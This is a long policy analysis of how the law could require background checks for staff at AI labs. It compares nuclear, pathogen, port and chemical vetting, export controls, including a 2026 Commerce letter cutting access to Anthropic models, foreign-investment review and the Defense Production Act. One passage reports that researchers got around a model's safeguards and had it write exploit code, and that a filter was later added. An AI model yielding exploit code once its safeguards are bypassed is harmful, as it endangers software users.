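Most nuclear power plant workers hold no clearance, but they need what the industry calls access authorization. Section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Fingerprinting for criminal history record checks*, requires the criminal record check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the rest of the background check under its general power over the plants it licenses.

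The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* requires a plant's operator to check anyone who will enter protected areas without an escort. The operator must also check anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, including remotely. An engineer who can adjust a plant's systems from home therefore needs authorization even if she never visits the site.

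The applicant signs a consent form and provides her personal history. The operator confirms her identity, asks her employers from the past three years about her, reads her credit report and talks to people who know her. It sends her fingerprints through the Commission to the FBI, which returns any criminal record. She also takes a standard psychological test, and a psychologist or psychiatrist interviews her if the results are worrying or her job is critical to safety.

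A company official reviews the applicant's whole file and decides whether she is "trustworthy and reliable". No fixed list of crimes disqualifies her, but refusing consent or lying on the form is enough for a denial. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access* bars the company from rejecting her solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal, and from using the FBI's information to discriminate by national origin.

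A person being checked can see her FBI record and has at least ten days to start challenging it before the company can reject her because of it. If the company denies her access, it must give its reasons and arrange an impartial review by its own management. The rule provides no appeal to a government body. Other plants can't let her in, even with an escort, until she passes a complete new check.

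The information in her file is valid for only 30 days, so the company has to decide soon after the file is complete. The Commission does not appear to publish a count of the people covered. The country has more than 50 plants with several hundred staff each, plus contractors who come in for refuelling, so the total is probably well into the tens of thousands.

Employees at a nuclear plant must report their own arrests and any worrying behaviour by colleagues. The company repeats the criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for reactor operators, network administrators and others in sensitive jobs.

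The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would relax some of these requirements. It would end the repeat credit checks, which the Commission thinks add little, and excuse supervisors from annual reviews of people they see often. Plants could skip the psychological assessment if they showed that no achievable sabotage would cause a serious accident. The whole proposal, most of which doesn't concern vetting, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

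The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the purpose of the proposal is to save plant owners money. The proposed change to credit checks would matter more at an AI lab than at a reactor, because debt is a common motive for selling secrets and does not show up in arrest records.

### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

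The pathogen rules give employers much less say. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that autumn, barred several classes of people from possessing the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 then required the government to control who has access to them. *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains this requirement, also calls for safeguards proportionate to each agent's risk.

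*Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids a laboratory to give anyone access to these materials until the Department of Health and Human Services or the Department of Agriculture approves that person. The FBI does the background check. Access includes the ability to get hold of an agent or toxin, so a cleaner with a key to the freezer needs approval even if she never opens it. Without approval, she can work in the room only if an approved person escorts her or the laboratory secures the materials against her in some other way.

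The applicant sends the FBI a form and her fingerprints. According to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), analysts search criminal, immigration, court and some mental health records, along with classified FBI databases. They look mainly for disqualifiers that Congress wrote into law.

The disqualifiers listed in the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* include a conviction or pending charge for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, commitment to a mental institution and a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. Marijuana use in the past year counts, even in a state where it is legal.

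Non-citizens can be approved if they are in the country with a valid visa or permanent residence. Visa holders from countries that the State Department has designated state sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, cannot be approved. China and Russia are not on that list.

Officials may also refuse anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of involvement with terrorists or of being an agent of a foreign power. Anyone refused, for any reason, has 180 days to appeal in writing and stays barred in the meantime. Approval lasts up to three years, and the FBI automatically receives notice if the police arrest the approved person during that time.

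In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 8,902 active assessments at 230 organizations and denied access to 18 people. From the start of the program to July 2024, the FBI completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, or about 0.6 per cent. The FBI's slides do not separate restrictions on suspected foreign agents from those on people with old convictions. By April 2009, the FBI had counted 190 restrictions and 55 appeals.

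The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* describes a slow start, with 3,855 applications pending in November 2003. By the end of 2004, the FBI was routinely finishing assessments within 45 days. The 45-day figure is more than 20 years old, but the check still consists mostly of database searches, so it should not take much longer now.

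### Ports and chemical plants

The Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002 created the port credential that crane operators need. Lorry drivers and sailors who enter secure areas without an escort also need it, and roughly two million people hold one.

The Transportation Security Administration decides who gets the card. Permanent residents and people with certain visas are eligible. A conviction for espionage, treason or terrorism bars an applicant for life. Many other serious crimes, such as robbery or drug dealing, disqualify an applicant for seven years after conviction or five years after release from prison. Applicants can appeal if the record is wrong, ask for a waiver for many of the listed crimes, and take some refusals to an administrative law judge. Workers had weaker protections under the Cold War port-screening scheme that a federal appeals court rejected in *Parker v. Lester*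 (1955). The agency is supposed to answer a first application within 30 days.

Chemical plants had a lighter check under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007. Companies with dangerous chemicals checked their workers' identities, criminal records and right to work, and DHS compared the names of workers and visitors with the terrorist watchlist. An official said the comparison identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND.

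Congress had given the chemical programme an expiry date. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority lapsed on 28 July. Companies could still check criminal records themselves, but DHS could no longer compare names with the watchlist for them. If a vetting law for AI labs lapsed, a lab's security team could likewise repeat every check except those that rely on records only the government can search.

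### Would these checks catch a recruited insider?

The regimes differ most in how much judgement they allow.

| Regime | Who decides | What counts | Visa holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Government | The whole person, including foreign ties | Normally excluded |
| Nuclear plant | Company | Trustworthiness and reliability | Eligible |
| Pathogen laboratory | Government | Listed disqualifiers, or an agency's existing suspicion | Eligible, except from a few countries |
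| Port | Government | Listed crimes, immigration status, links to terrorism | Some eligible |
| Chemical plant, until 2023 | Company, with a government watchlist search | Criminal record, right to work, links to terrorism | Eligible if allowed to work |

Suppose a foreign intelligence service pays a researcher at the test lab to copy the lab's model weights. She has no criminal record, and her brother works for a company owned by the same foreign state. She would pass the port check, and she would pass the pathogen check unless an agency already suspected her. A nuclear operator would read her credit report and speak to her former employers, but the rule does not require it to ask about her brother. A clearance investigator would ask about him, and an adjudicator might deny her a clearance because of the answer.

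The former OpenAI engineer would probably have passed the pathogen check too, since Saudi Arabia is not on the terrorism list and no agency is known to have suspected him when he was hired.

An initial check doesn't help if a researcher is recruited as a spy two years after she starts work. The nuclear rules are better suited to this than the others because they require colleagues to watch for changes in behaviour. But they were written to prevent sabotage, and a careful spy may behave normally.

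The best-known insider case in the pathogen field also involved someone with official access. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who had worked with anthrax for two decades, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, though some scientists still doubt this. He kept working with dangerous agents for years afterwards and died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Rules adopted in 2012 require laboratories that hold the riskiest agents to assess their staff's suitability themselves, in addition to getting FBI approval. This requirement applied to about half of registered organizations in 2024.

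A fixed list lets applicants judge roughly whether they will pass, and officials can't easily turn it into a test of applicants' politics. In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a test of that sort, a ban on Communist Party members working in defence plants. But a list that leaves out foreign ties gives poor protection against foreign intelligence services.

Mitch and colleagues suggest two ways to add checks for foreign ties without issuing clearances. In the first, the government would run selected parts of a background investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, and report the findings to the lab, which would decide what to do. These checks could cover non-citizens but would need new legal authority. In the second, a lab would submit names and receive only a pass or fail for each category of concern, such as espionage or terrorism.

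They warn that outdated records could produce false alarms, and that database searches may miss people who are careless or want money. Government investigators already have a backlog. The second option is closer to the pathogen check and would be faster. But it would share the main weakness of the June memorandum's vetting offer unless employees could see and contest the reason for a "fail", as nuclear plant workers can.

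### What a law for AI labs would have to name

No existing hazard law covers the test lab's 600 people with access to weights or unreleased models. If the lab opened a biology laboratory to test its models' advice, and five technicians handled live select agents there, the FBI would check those five. A model that could explain how to grow the agents would still fall outside the law, which controls the organisms and not knowledge about them. An agency could not close this gap by regulation, so Congress would have to pass a statute that named a new hazard.

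A statute could cover anyone able to copy the weights of a model above some threshold. Suppose 90 of a lab's 600 employees can copy them and the rest can only use unreleased models through an internal interface. If the statute used the pathogen rule's definition of access, it would cover the 90 and any administrator who could give herself permission to copy the files. The lab would have a strong reason to keep this group small, and a smaller group would make the weights safer even if nobody ever failed a check.

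Mitch and colleagues sketch a compulsory security regime for AI developers that sorts models into tiers by the amount of computation used to train them. A computation threshold would go out of date. The pathogen law instead uses a list of agents that officials review at least every two years. A similar list of AI models would need more frequent reviews, but officials could remove old models as they became harmless.

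A data centre would be the easiest hazard to inspect, since it has walls and a gate. However, the people who can enter it are mostly technicians and guards, and at a rented site few of them work for the lab. A law that covered only the building would miss a researcher who copied the weights from another city. Adding the nuclear rule's clause on remote electronic access would extend the law to her.

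If the government vetted a lab's team before a training run, the lab would have to choose the team weeks in advance, and the vetting would miss other employees who have access after the run ends, when the weights are most worth stealing. A planned run is more useful as a signal that officials should soon add the resulting model to the list.

Of these, a list of models combined with the remote-access clause comes closest to covering the actual risk. RAND's compulsory regime would enforce it through a new institute in the Commerce Department, with inspections, graduated penalties and the power to suspend a lab's operations. But RAND lists personnel vetting among the voluntary measures, and Mitch and colleagues leave detailed security requirements to be developed later. Congress or the new institute would have to decide who gets checked and for what.

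If Congress copied the pathogen rules and applied them to all 600 people at the test lab, the 120 permanent residents and most of the 120 visa holders would face no bar based on nationality. If four of the visa holders were Iranian, those four would lose access, whereas a clearance requirement would exclude all 240 noncitizens. At the pathogen program's historical rate, three or four other people would fail the background check. The number might be higher in California, where marijuana is legal and some engineers use it.

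The FBI would need to process 600 new assessments, about a fifth of the roughly 3,000 it must process each year to keep current approvals in force. At the old pace of 45 days, the lab could have most of the results within two months. Existing staff could keep working during that time if the law allowed it. Anyone who refused to be checked would lose access to the weights but could do other work if the lab had any.

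### Weights can be copied

Model weights are like pathogens in that someone can steal a copy without leaving the kind of gap that guards would notice if reactor fuel were stolen. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a few drops from a vial are enough to grow more of a pathogen, while the vial may look untouched. The pathogen rules address this risk by controlling who can reach the material, and Congress could protect weights on the same principle.

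Nuclear law requires some private employees to be vetted solely because they will see sensitive information, even if it is unclassified. Section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act requires fingerprint checks for people with access to Safeguards Information, which includes details such as a plant's security plans. The requirement applies even to companies that have only told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that they plan to apply for a licence.

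Because AI models can be copied, they are still harder to recover and guard than physical materials. A laboratory that dismisses a technician can change the locks and count the vials, but an AI lab that dismisses a researcher can't retrieve a copy she took home last month. Vetting the staff of every data centre that runs the model would also be slow and expensive, and an outside hacker would not have to pass a check.

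The lab therefore needs technical controls as well as vetting. Nuclear plants have had to keep Safeguards Information on computers with no network connection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June proposal would let staff view it over a network if the files stay on a protected central system and nobody can store them on an unapproved computer. An AI lab could similarly let researchers run experiments on the weights, but require a second vetted person to approve copying them out. A foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit two people instead of one.

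## Export controls and employees' nationality

Export law applies even to companies without government contracts, and it can cover information shared within a US workplace. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China, so the company needs a licence first. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used this rule to cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's two newest models.

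### What the law controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods and know-how, including those with military uses. The statute behind the EAR defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, software or another technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). BIS publishes a list of technologies that need a licence for export to some or all countries.

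The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military equipment. Under the ITAR, "technical data" means information needed to design, develop, operate or produce an item on the government's munitions list.

Neither definition depends on who or what produced the information, so a chatbot's answer can qualify. Khawam and Schnabel's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security, describes a test by the Law Reform Institute and an expert who used to analyse munitions questions for the State Department. They asked public models from four leading American developers plain questions, and every model gave information that probably counted as technical data for at least one type of military item. The testers did not build anything from the answers, so the accuracy of the answers is unknown.

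Published information generally falls outside both sets of rules. The EAR also exempts basic research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* explains. A lab's secret training methods don't qualify for this exemption, but most aren't on BIS's list.

In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most heavily trained closed models to the export control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new controls that came with the removal cover chips and chipmaking, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

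Export law therefore affects the test lab's ordinary work only occasionally. It could matter if a visa holder asked an unreleased model about rocket engines and got controlled data in reply, if the lab started designing its own chips, or if the lab received a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

### When showing becomes exporting

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. Releasing object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, does not count as a deemed export.

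Suppose the test lab sets up a chip design team that works with controlled files. It hires an engineer who was born in Iran, later became a Canadian citizen and now works in California on a visa.

The lab must first ask whether the employee would receive a release. A demonstration, spoken briefing or site visit can count as one, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. But she has to learn something from it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that under a 2016 rule, a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is merely potential access. This definition of release is narrower than the pathogen rule's definition of access.

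Green-card holders, naturalized citizens and protected refugees and asylees are exempt from the deemed export rule, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The engineer has only a visa, so the rule covers her.

Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as an export to the country of her most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An employee who has held Iranian citizenship but most recently became a citizen or permanent resident of Canada therefore counts as Canadian. If someone's status is unclear, BIS decides by looking at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties to each country (BIS's *Deemed exports*). The ITAR is much stricter and treats a release to the same employee as an export to every country where she has ever held citizenship, including Iran.

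A lab needs a licence to share technology with a foreign employee only if sending the same technology to the employee's country would require one. If files could go to Canada without a licence, a Canadian employee can open them without one, but a Chinese colleague probably cannot. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exempt some releases to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers nationals of China.

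### How officials judge an application

Each application covers one person. The company submits the employee's passport, visa, proof of the right to work and résumé, with a letter explaining the job. BIS judges the application under the same policy as a shipment to her country (BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals*). It generally approves these applications unless it sees an unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorized users, according to Locke Lord (2024). The government vets the employee less thoroughly than it would for a clearance, because she does not have to fill in the long questionnaire.

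BIS has nine days for an initial review of a license application and can then refer it to other agencies, which have 30 days to respond. Disagreements go up to interagency committees. BIS must decide the case or send it to the president within 90 days, though that period can be paused while the applicant answers questions (CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*).

BIS took an average of 62 days to process about 30,500 license applications of all kinds in 2025, which it presents as prompt given that year's 43-day government shutdown. The average was 38 days in 2023, according to a critical letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July. The letter cites reports that BIS has held some routine applications indefinitely. The company must keep the employee away from the controlled work while her application is pending.

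### Technology control plans

A technology control plan sets out which employees may reach controlled technology and how the company enforces the limits. When a plan has to accompany a licence application, BIS looks for six elements (BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*):

- commitment from management
- physical security
- information security
- screening of staff
- training
- self-evaluation

A chip company would typically record who opens which file. An AI lab would also need to record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses, since a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file.

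The most detailed screening test is in the ITAR. eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers* applies to foreign companies that lawfully receive American military items and employ people of other nationalities. For example, a Swedish manufacturer can show American technical data to an Indian engineer on its staff without asking the State Department by requiring him to have a Swedish security clearance. Alternatively, it can have him sign a secrecy agreement and screen him for "substantive contacts" with prohibited countries such as China.

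Nationality alone does not bar an engineer, but substantive contacts with the most restricted countries are presumed to pose a risk. These contacts include regular travel to such a country, continuing contact with its nationals, a home or business ties there, and pay from there. The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to American investigators on request.

An American lab can't use this exemption for its own foreign staff. If one of them needs ITAR technical data, the lab needs State Department approval.

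### The June 2026 letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it. Amazon researchers then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

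At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving access to any foreign person "wherever located", and it explicitly covered deemed exports (News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer, and Commerce threatened criminal charges in the letter (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*).

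Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specifics (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its foreign employees lost access too. Some analysts at the National Security Agency also lost Mythos 5 (Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

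On 26 June, Lutnick loosened the controls with a second letter, which let approved organizations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The letter did not change the rules for Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which has more safeguards. This suggests that the staff were never the government's main worry. They lost access because the standard legal definition of an export covers giving foreign employees access.

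On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments Lutnick cited in return: Anthropic would look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, early access for government testers, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of the published commitments involves vetting employees.

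Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. It published no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' nationality, which could make a narrower shutdown possible next time.

### Was the letter lawful?

Commerce often uses "is informed" letters, which tell one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China have received them fairly regularly, according to Just Security. The letter to Anthropic rested on two provisions:

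- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries that includes China and Russia, but Lutnick's letter covered all foreign persons, including British customers and Canadian employees. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds that broadly.

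Using a model probably does not count as a release either, because the customer gets answers without seeing the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access.

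Commerce's best reply is that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because rivals can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. But Commerce would have to explain why this counts as a release when the possibility of reverse-engineering object code does not.

Four members of the House, two from each party, also questioned the procedure, asking Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global (2026)). A legal software company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

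These objections mostly help customers and employees who only use a model. An employee who copies the weights has received the model itself, which Harvard Law Review considers probably a release. A future letter limited to weights and a few countries would therefore be much harder to challenge.

### One letter at the test lab

If the test lab received a letter like Anthropic's about its next model, the 120 visa holders in the sensitive group would lose access that evening, and the other 480 people in the group would keep it. A clearance requirement would exclude 240 people, including those 120.

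Under the letter, access would depend on immigration status, which is a crude guide to risk. A Chinese citizen with a green card would keep her access, while a British colleague on a work visa would lose his. None of the 360 U.S. citizens would face any check, so one who was selling secrets could continue.

Before its employees could return to work, the lab would have to file 120 licence applications, less than 0.5% of the number BIS handles in a year. At the 2025 average processing time, the employees would wait about two months. The lab could not get licences for employees who refused to hand over their documents, and would have to keep them off the model. A company that wilfully ignored the letter would risk prosecution, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

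Commerce could do all this without a new statute, at least for weights. It could put weights back on its control list by rule, or use a temporary holding category for technologies it has not yet classified. A general control on using models would be easier to defend if Congress passed the remote-access bill.

### Khawam and Schnabel's proposal

In Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel propose that labs vet people in technology control plans according to what each employee can reach:

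| Employee's access | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watchlists |
| Queries to unreleased models, or tests of dangerous capabilities | Review of substantive contacts, adapted from section 126.18 |
| Ability to move raw weights or switch off safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from security clearances |

They accept that some people would still need licences, most of them Chinese nationals. The ITAR is harder to satisfy, because its policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals and a lab can't always predict whether a model's answer will be technical data. They would keep Chinese nationals out of work designed to draw weapons information from the models, such as some biological and nuclear tests, but let them use the models for other work.

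The June presidential memorandum offers help with personnel vetting that a lab would otherwise lack. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that counterintelligence agencies keep the sensitive details and give the lab only a recommendation. This would also reduce friction with California's background-check law.

Suppose again that 90 of the test lab's 600 employees can copy the weights. If the lab covered everyone, the strictest checks would apply to those 90 and the contacts review to the other 510. Export law gives the lab a reason to check only the 120 visa holders, about 18 of whom would be among the 90 if they were spread evenly. The plan works much better if it covers all 600, because it would then include citizens and the lab would be less exposed to a claim of citizenship discrimination.

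The contacts review is the weakest part. Under section 126.18, "continuing contact" with a country's nationals counts against an employee, so a Chinese researcher's weekly phone calls to her parents would count against her. If labs copied the test literally, they would end up excluding people by nationality. Ties to Saudi Arabia, like those alleged against the former OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026, would not count, because the country is not on the ITAR's list of prohibited countries. The clearance-style criteria in the top tier are better in both respects, because they cover influence from any country and allow the reviewer to consider the whole person.

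### The case for stricter limits

Before the June executive order, some administration officials suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models altogether. Khawam and Schnabel, citing The Information, report that the order left this out because the industry objected.

The best argument for a ban is that vetting cannot stop a foreign state from putting pressure on someone. An honest researcher with parents in China may pass every check and later have to choose between her employer and her family. Chinese law also requires citizens to help the country's intelligence services. The US government already applies this reasoning to weapons, and its policy under ITAR is to deny export licenses for Chinese nationals.

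Supporters can also point to a gap in the existing controls. Since October 2022, companies have been able to release certain advanced chip technology to Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence. The Commerce Department's inspector general examined this exclusion in a report on unauthorized releases to China (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*). The report found no improper approvals in a sample of 76 of the 17,801 licences for exports to China. Licensing officers therefore seem to handle the cases they review well, but the exclusion means that many cases are never reviewed.

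But a ban on foreign staff would cut off 120 people's access to the test lab's models to guard against the few whom a foreign state might pressure. It would not cover a Chinese-born permanent resident or citizen whose parents live in the same city. A foreign intelligence service that lost its visa-holding recruits could approach a citizen in debt instead.

A narrower limit is easier to justify. The government could require a licence before nationals of a few countries can copy weights, which might affect half a dozen people at the test lab. Those employees could still run experiments on the weights without copying them, and the lab could extend the two-person rule for copying to cover citizens as well.

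## Vetting as a condition of a merger, licence or emergency order

Officials can use some federal powers over private companies to bargain for staff vetting, even though those powers do not mention it. A company may need federal approval to take a foreign investor's money or get a telecoms licence, and officials can ask for staff checks in return. Under emergency law, the president can order a company to serve the government and may be able to attach security terms. In 2026 the Pentagon tried cruder pressure, threatening to cut Anthropic off unless it accepted new contract terms.

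### Foreign investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. According to HSF Kramer (2026), it can review any deal that gives a foreign person control of a US business. It can also review smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data, but only if the stake comes with certain rights, such as a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to unpublished technical information.

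Most companies can choose whether to notify the committee, but it can review a deal that nobody reported, even after the deal has closed. If it finds a risk, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement, in which the companies promise safeguards and the agencies get the right to check them. If no safeguard is good enough, the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell.

Some of these safeguards concern staff. The law firm Reed Smith lists measures from 2025 that include security committees, proxy agreements and rules barring certain categories of personnel from certain positions. It also tells companies to budget for government-approved security directors.

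Most of the agreements are confidential, but some terms are public. Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025 after agreeing that the American company's chief executive and most of its directors would be US citizens. This citizenship rule covers a few top posts and does not require anyone to investigate the people who hold them.

TikTok offered much more in a 2022 draft agreement, under which a separate American subsidiary, with security directors subject to government approval, would have handled US users' data. Officials rejected the draft because they did not trust TikTok's Chinese owner and doubted that they could monitor such a large and fast-changing body of software, a problem they would also face with an AI lab.

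The committee may address only risks that arise from the deal under review. It could ask a lab to keep an investor's representatives away from the model weights and to have screened staff enforce the separation. It would struggle to justify background checks on researchers who never deal with the investor. But a company in a hurry to close a deal may accept a term it could have fought in court.

Current policy also discourages continuing staff checks. The law firm A&O Shearman describes a February 2025 presidential memo that sets out a preference for "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time" over open-ended obligations. Staff vetting is open-ended because people join and leave, and existing employees can develop new risks, such as debt.

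Enforcement has also weakened. According to the National Law Review, the committee announced its largest fine, $60 million, in August 2024 for breaches of a national security agreement, and its agencies made 79 site visits that year. In 2025 they made 40 visits to check on 234 agreements, and the committee does not appear to have fined anyone.

The foreign fund that owns 8 per cent of the test lab has no board seat, so the committee probably can't review its stake. The committee's definition of critical technology also draws on the export control lists, which no longer include model weights. The lab's records of what users tell its chatbot about their health might still count as sensitive personal data.

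Suppose the fund now asks for a board observer seat, and the committee decides that it can review the change. The committee asks the lab to appoint an approved security officer and to let only screened citizens serve as the ten administrators who control access to the weights. If four of the ten are non-citizens, they lose those posts. The government has a say over only ten of the 600 people who can access weights or unreleased models, and the lab can avoid even this by refusing the fund the seat.

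### Telecoms licences

A company needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to carry calls between the United States and other countries or to land an undersea cable on an American shore. If the applicant has significant foreign owners, the FCC normally asks a group of security agencies for advice. The group, known as Team Telecom, worked informally for years until President Trump formalized it in April 2020 with *Executive Order 13913* (2020). The attorney general chairs it, and the secretaries of defence and homeland security are the other members.

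The applicant answers detailed questions about its owners, its officers and how it would protect customers' communications. The group then has 120 days for a first review and can take another 90 if it needs them. According to the Justice Department's *Team Telecom*, the group can advise the FCC to grant the licence, with or without conditions, or to refuse or revoke it. The agencies have no separate power to investigate a cable company's engineers, so they get staff checks by telling the applicant what it must promise before they will support the licence.

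The best-known example dates from 2003, when a Singaporean company was buying control of Global Crossing, whose fibre-optic network linked four continents. *The Washington Post* reported in 2013 that the resulting security agreement required that US citizens handle the government's surveillance requests. The government screened them and swore them to secrecy, and in many cases they could not tell the company's own executives what they were doing. Global Crossing accepted government vetting of some of its staff because it needed federal approval for the sale, not because it was acting as a defence contractor.

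A licence holder can still lose its licence after approval. Bressie (2020) warned in the briefing *President Trump Formalizes Team Telecom Process* that Trump's order left significant loopholes in the deadlines and increased the risk that the FCC would revoke existing licences. Five days after he signed it, the agencies recommended revoking China Telecom's American licence, and the FCC revoked it in 2021.

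An AI lab does not need a telecoms licence to train or sell a model. If the test lab and a foreign partner built an undersea cable to connect their data centres, Team Telecom might ask them to screen the network engineers who run the American end. There might be eight of these engineers, and none would need access to the model weights. A licence for training or releasing advanced models would give officials the same leverage to have researchers screened, but no such licence exists.

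### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to help the president direct private industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the parts still in force. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and several separate powers, such as gathering information and making voluntary agreements with industry.

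Most of the Act is in force, but only through a series of short extensions. Those parts lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that the annual defence act then extended them to 30 September 2026. The U.S. Congress later moved the date to 11 December in a stopgap spending law. No further extension had appeared by early December. The law behind CFIUS is part of the same Act but has no expiry date.

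**Priority orders.** If the president ordered a lab to supply a model for a classified Pentagon network, the lab would have to get clearances for the staff who did the work. This is the most natural way to use Title I for vetting, but its reach is limited. The Act excludes "contracts of employment" from the contracts the president can prioritize, so he could not use it to make an engineer do the work or accept an investigation. The lab would also have to sign a security agreement to get a facility clearance, and it is unclear whether a priority order could force it to sign. Even if everyone complied, the order would cover only the people who did the work. At the test lab, that would be 20 engineers, the same number as under the small classified contract, but the lab would not have chosen to take on the work.

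A president would have a weak case for ordering vetting itself under the Defense Production Act on the theory that protecting the weights is a service to national defence. The test lab sells access to models, and the rules for priority orders let a company reject an order for a service it does not perform. History also counts against the theory, since officials who wanted to screen dock workers in 1950 relied on a separate port security law that Congress had passed a month before the Act. The original Act had a title on labour disputes, but Congress let it expire in 1953.

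A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 and restrict Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but no companion bill had appeared in the Senate by August. The restriction is fairly loose, because a president can declare a national emergency on his own and dozens are already in effect.

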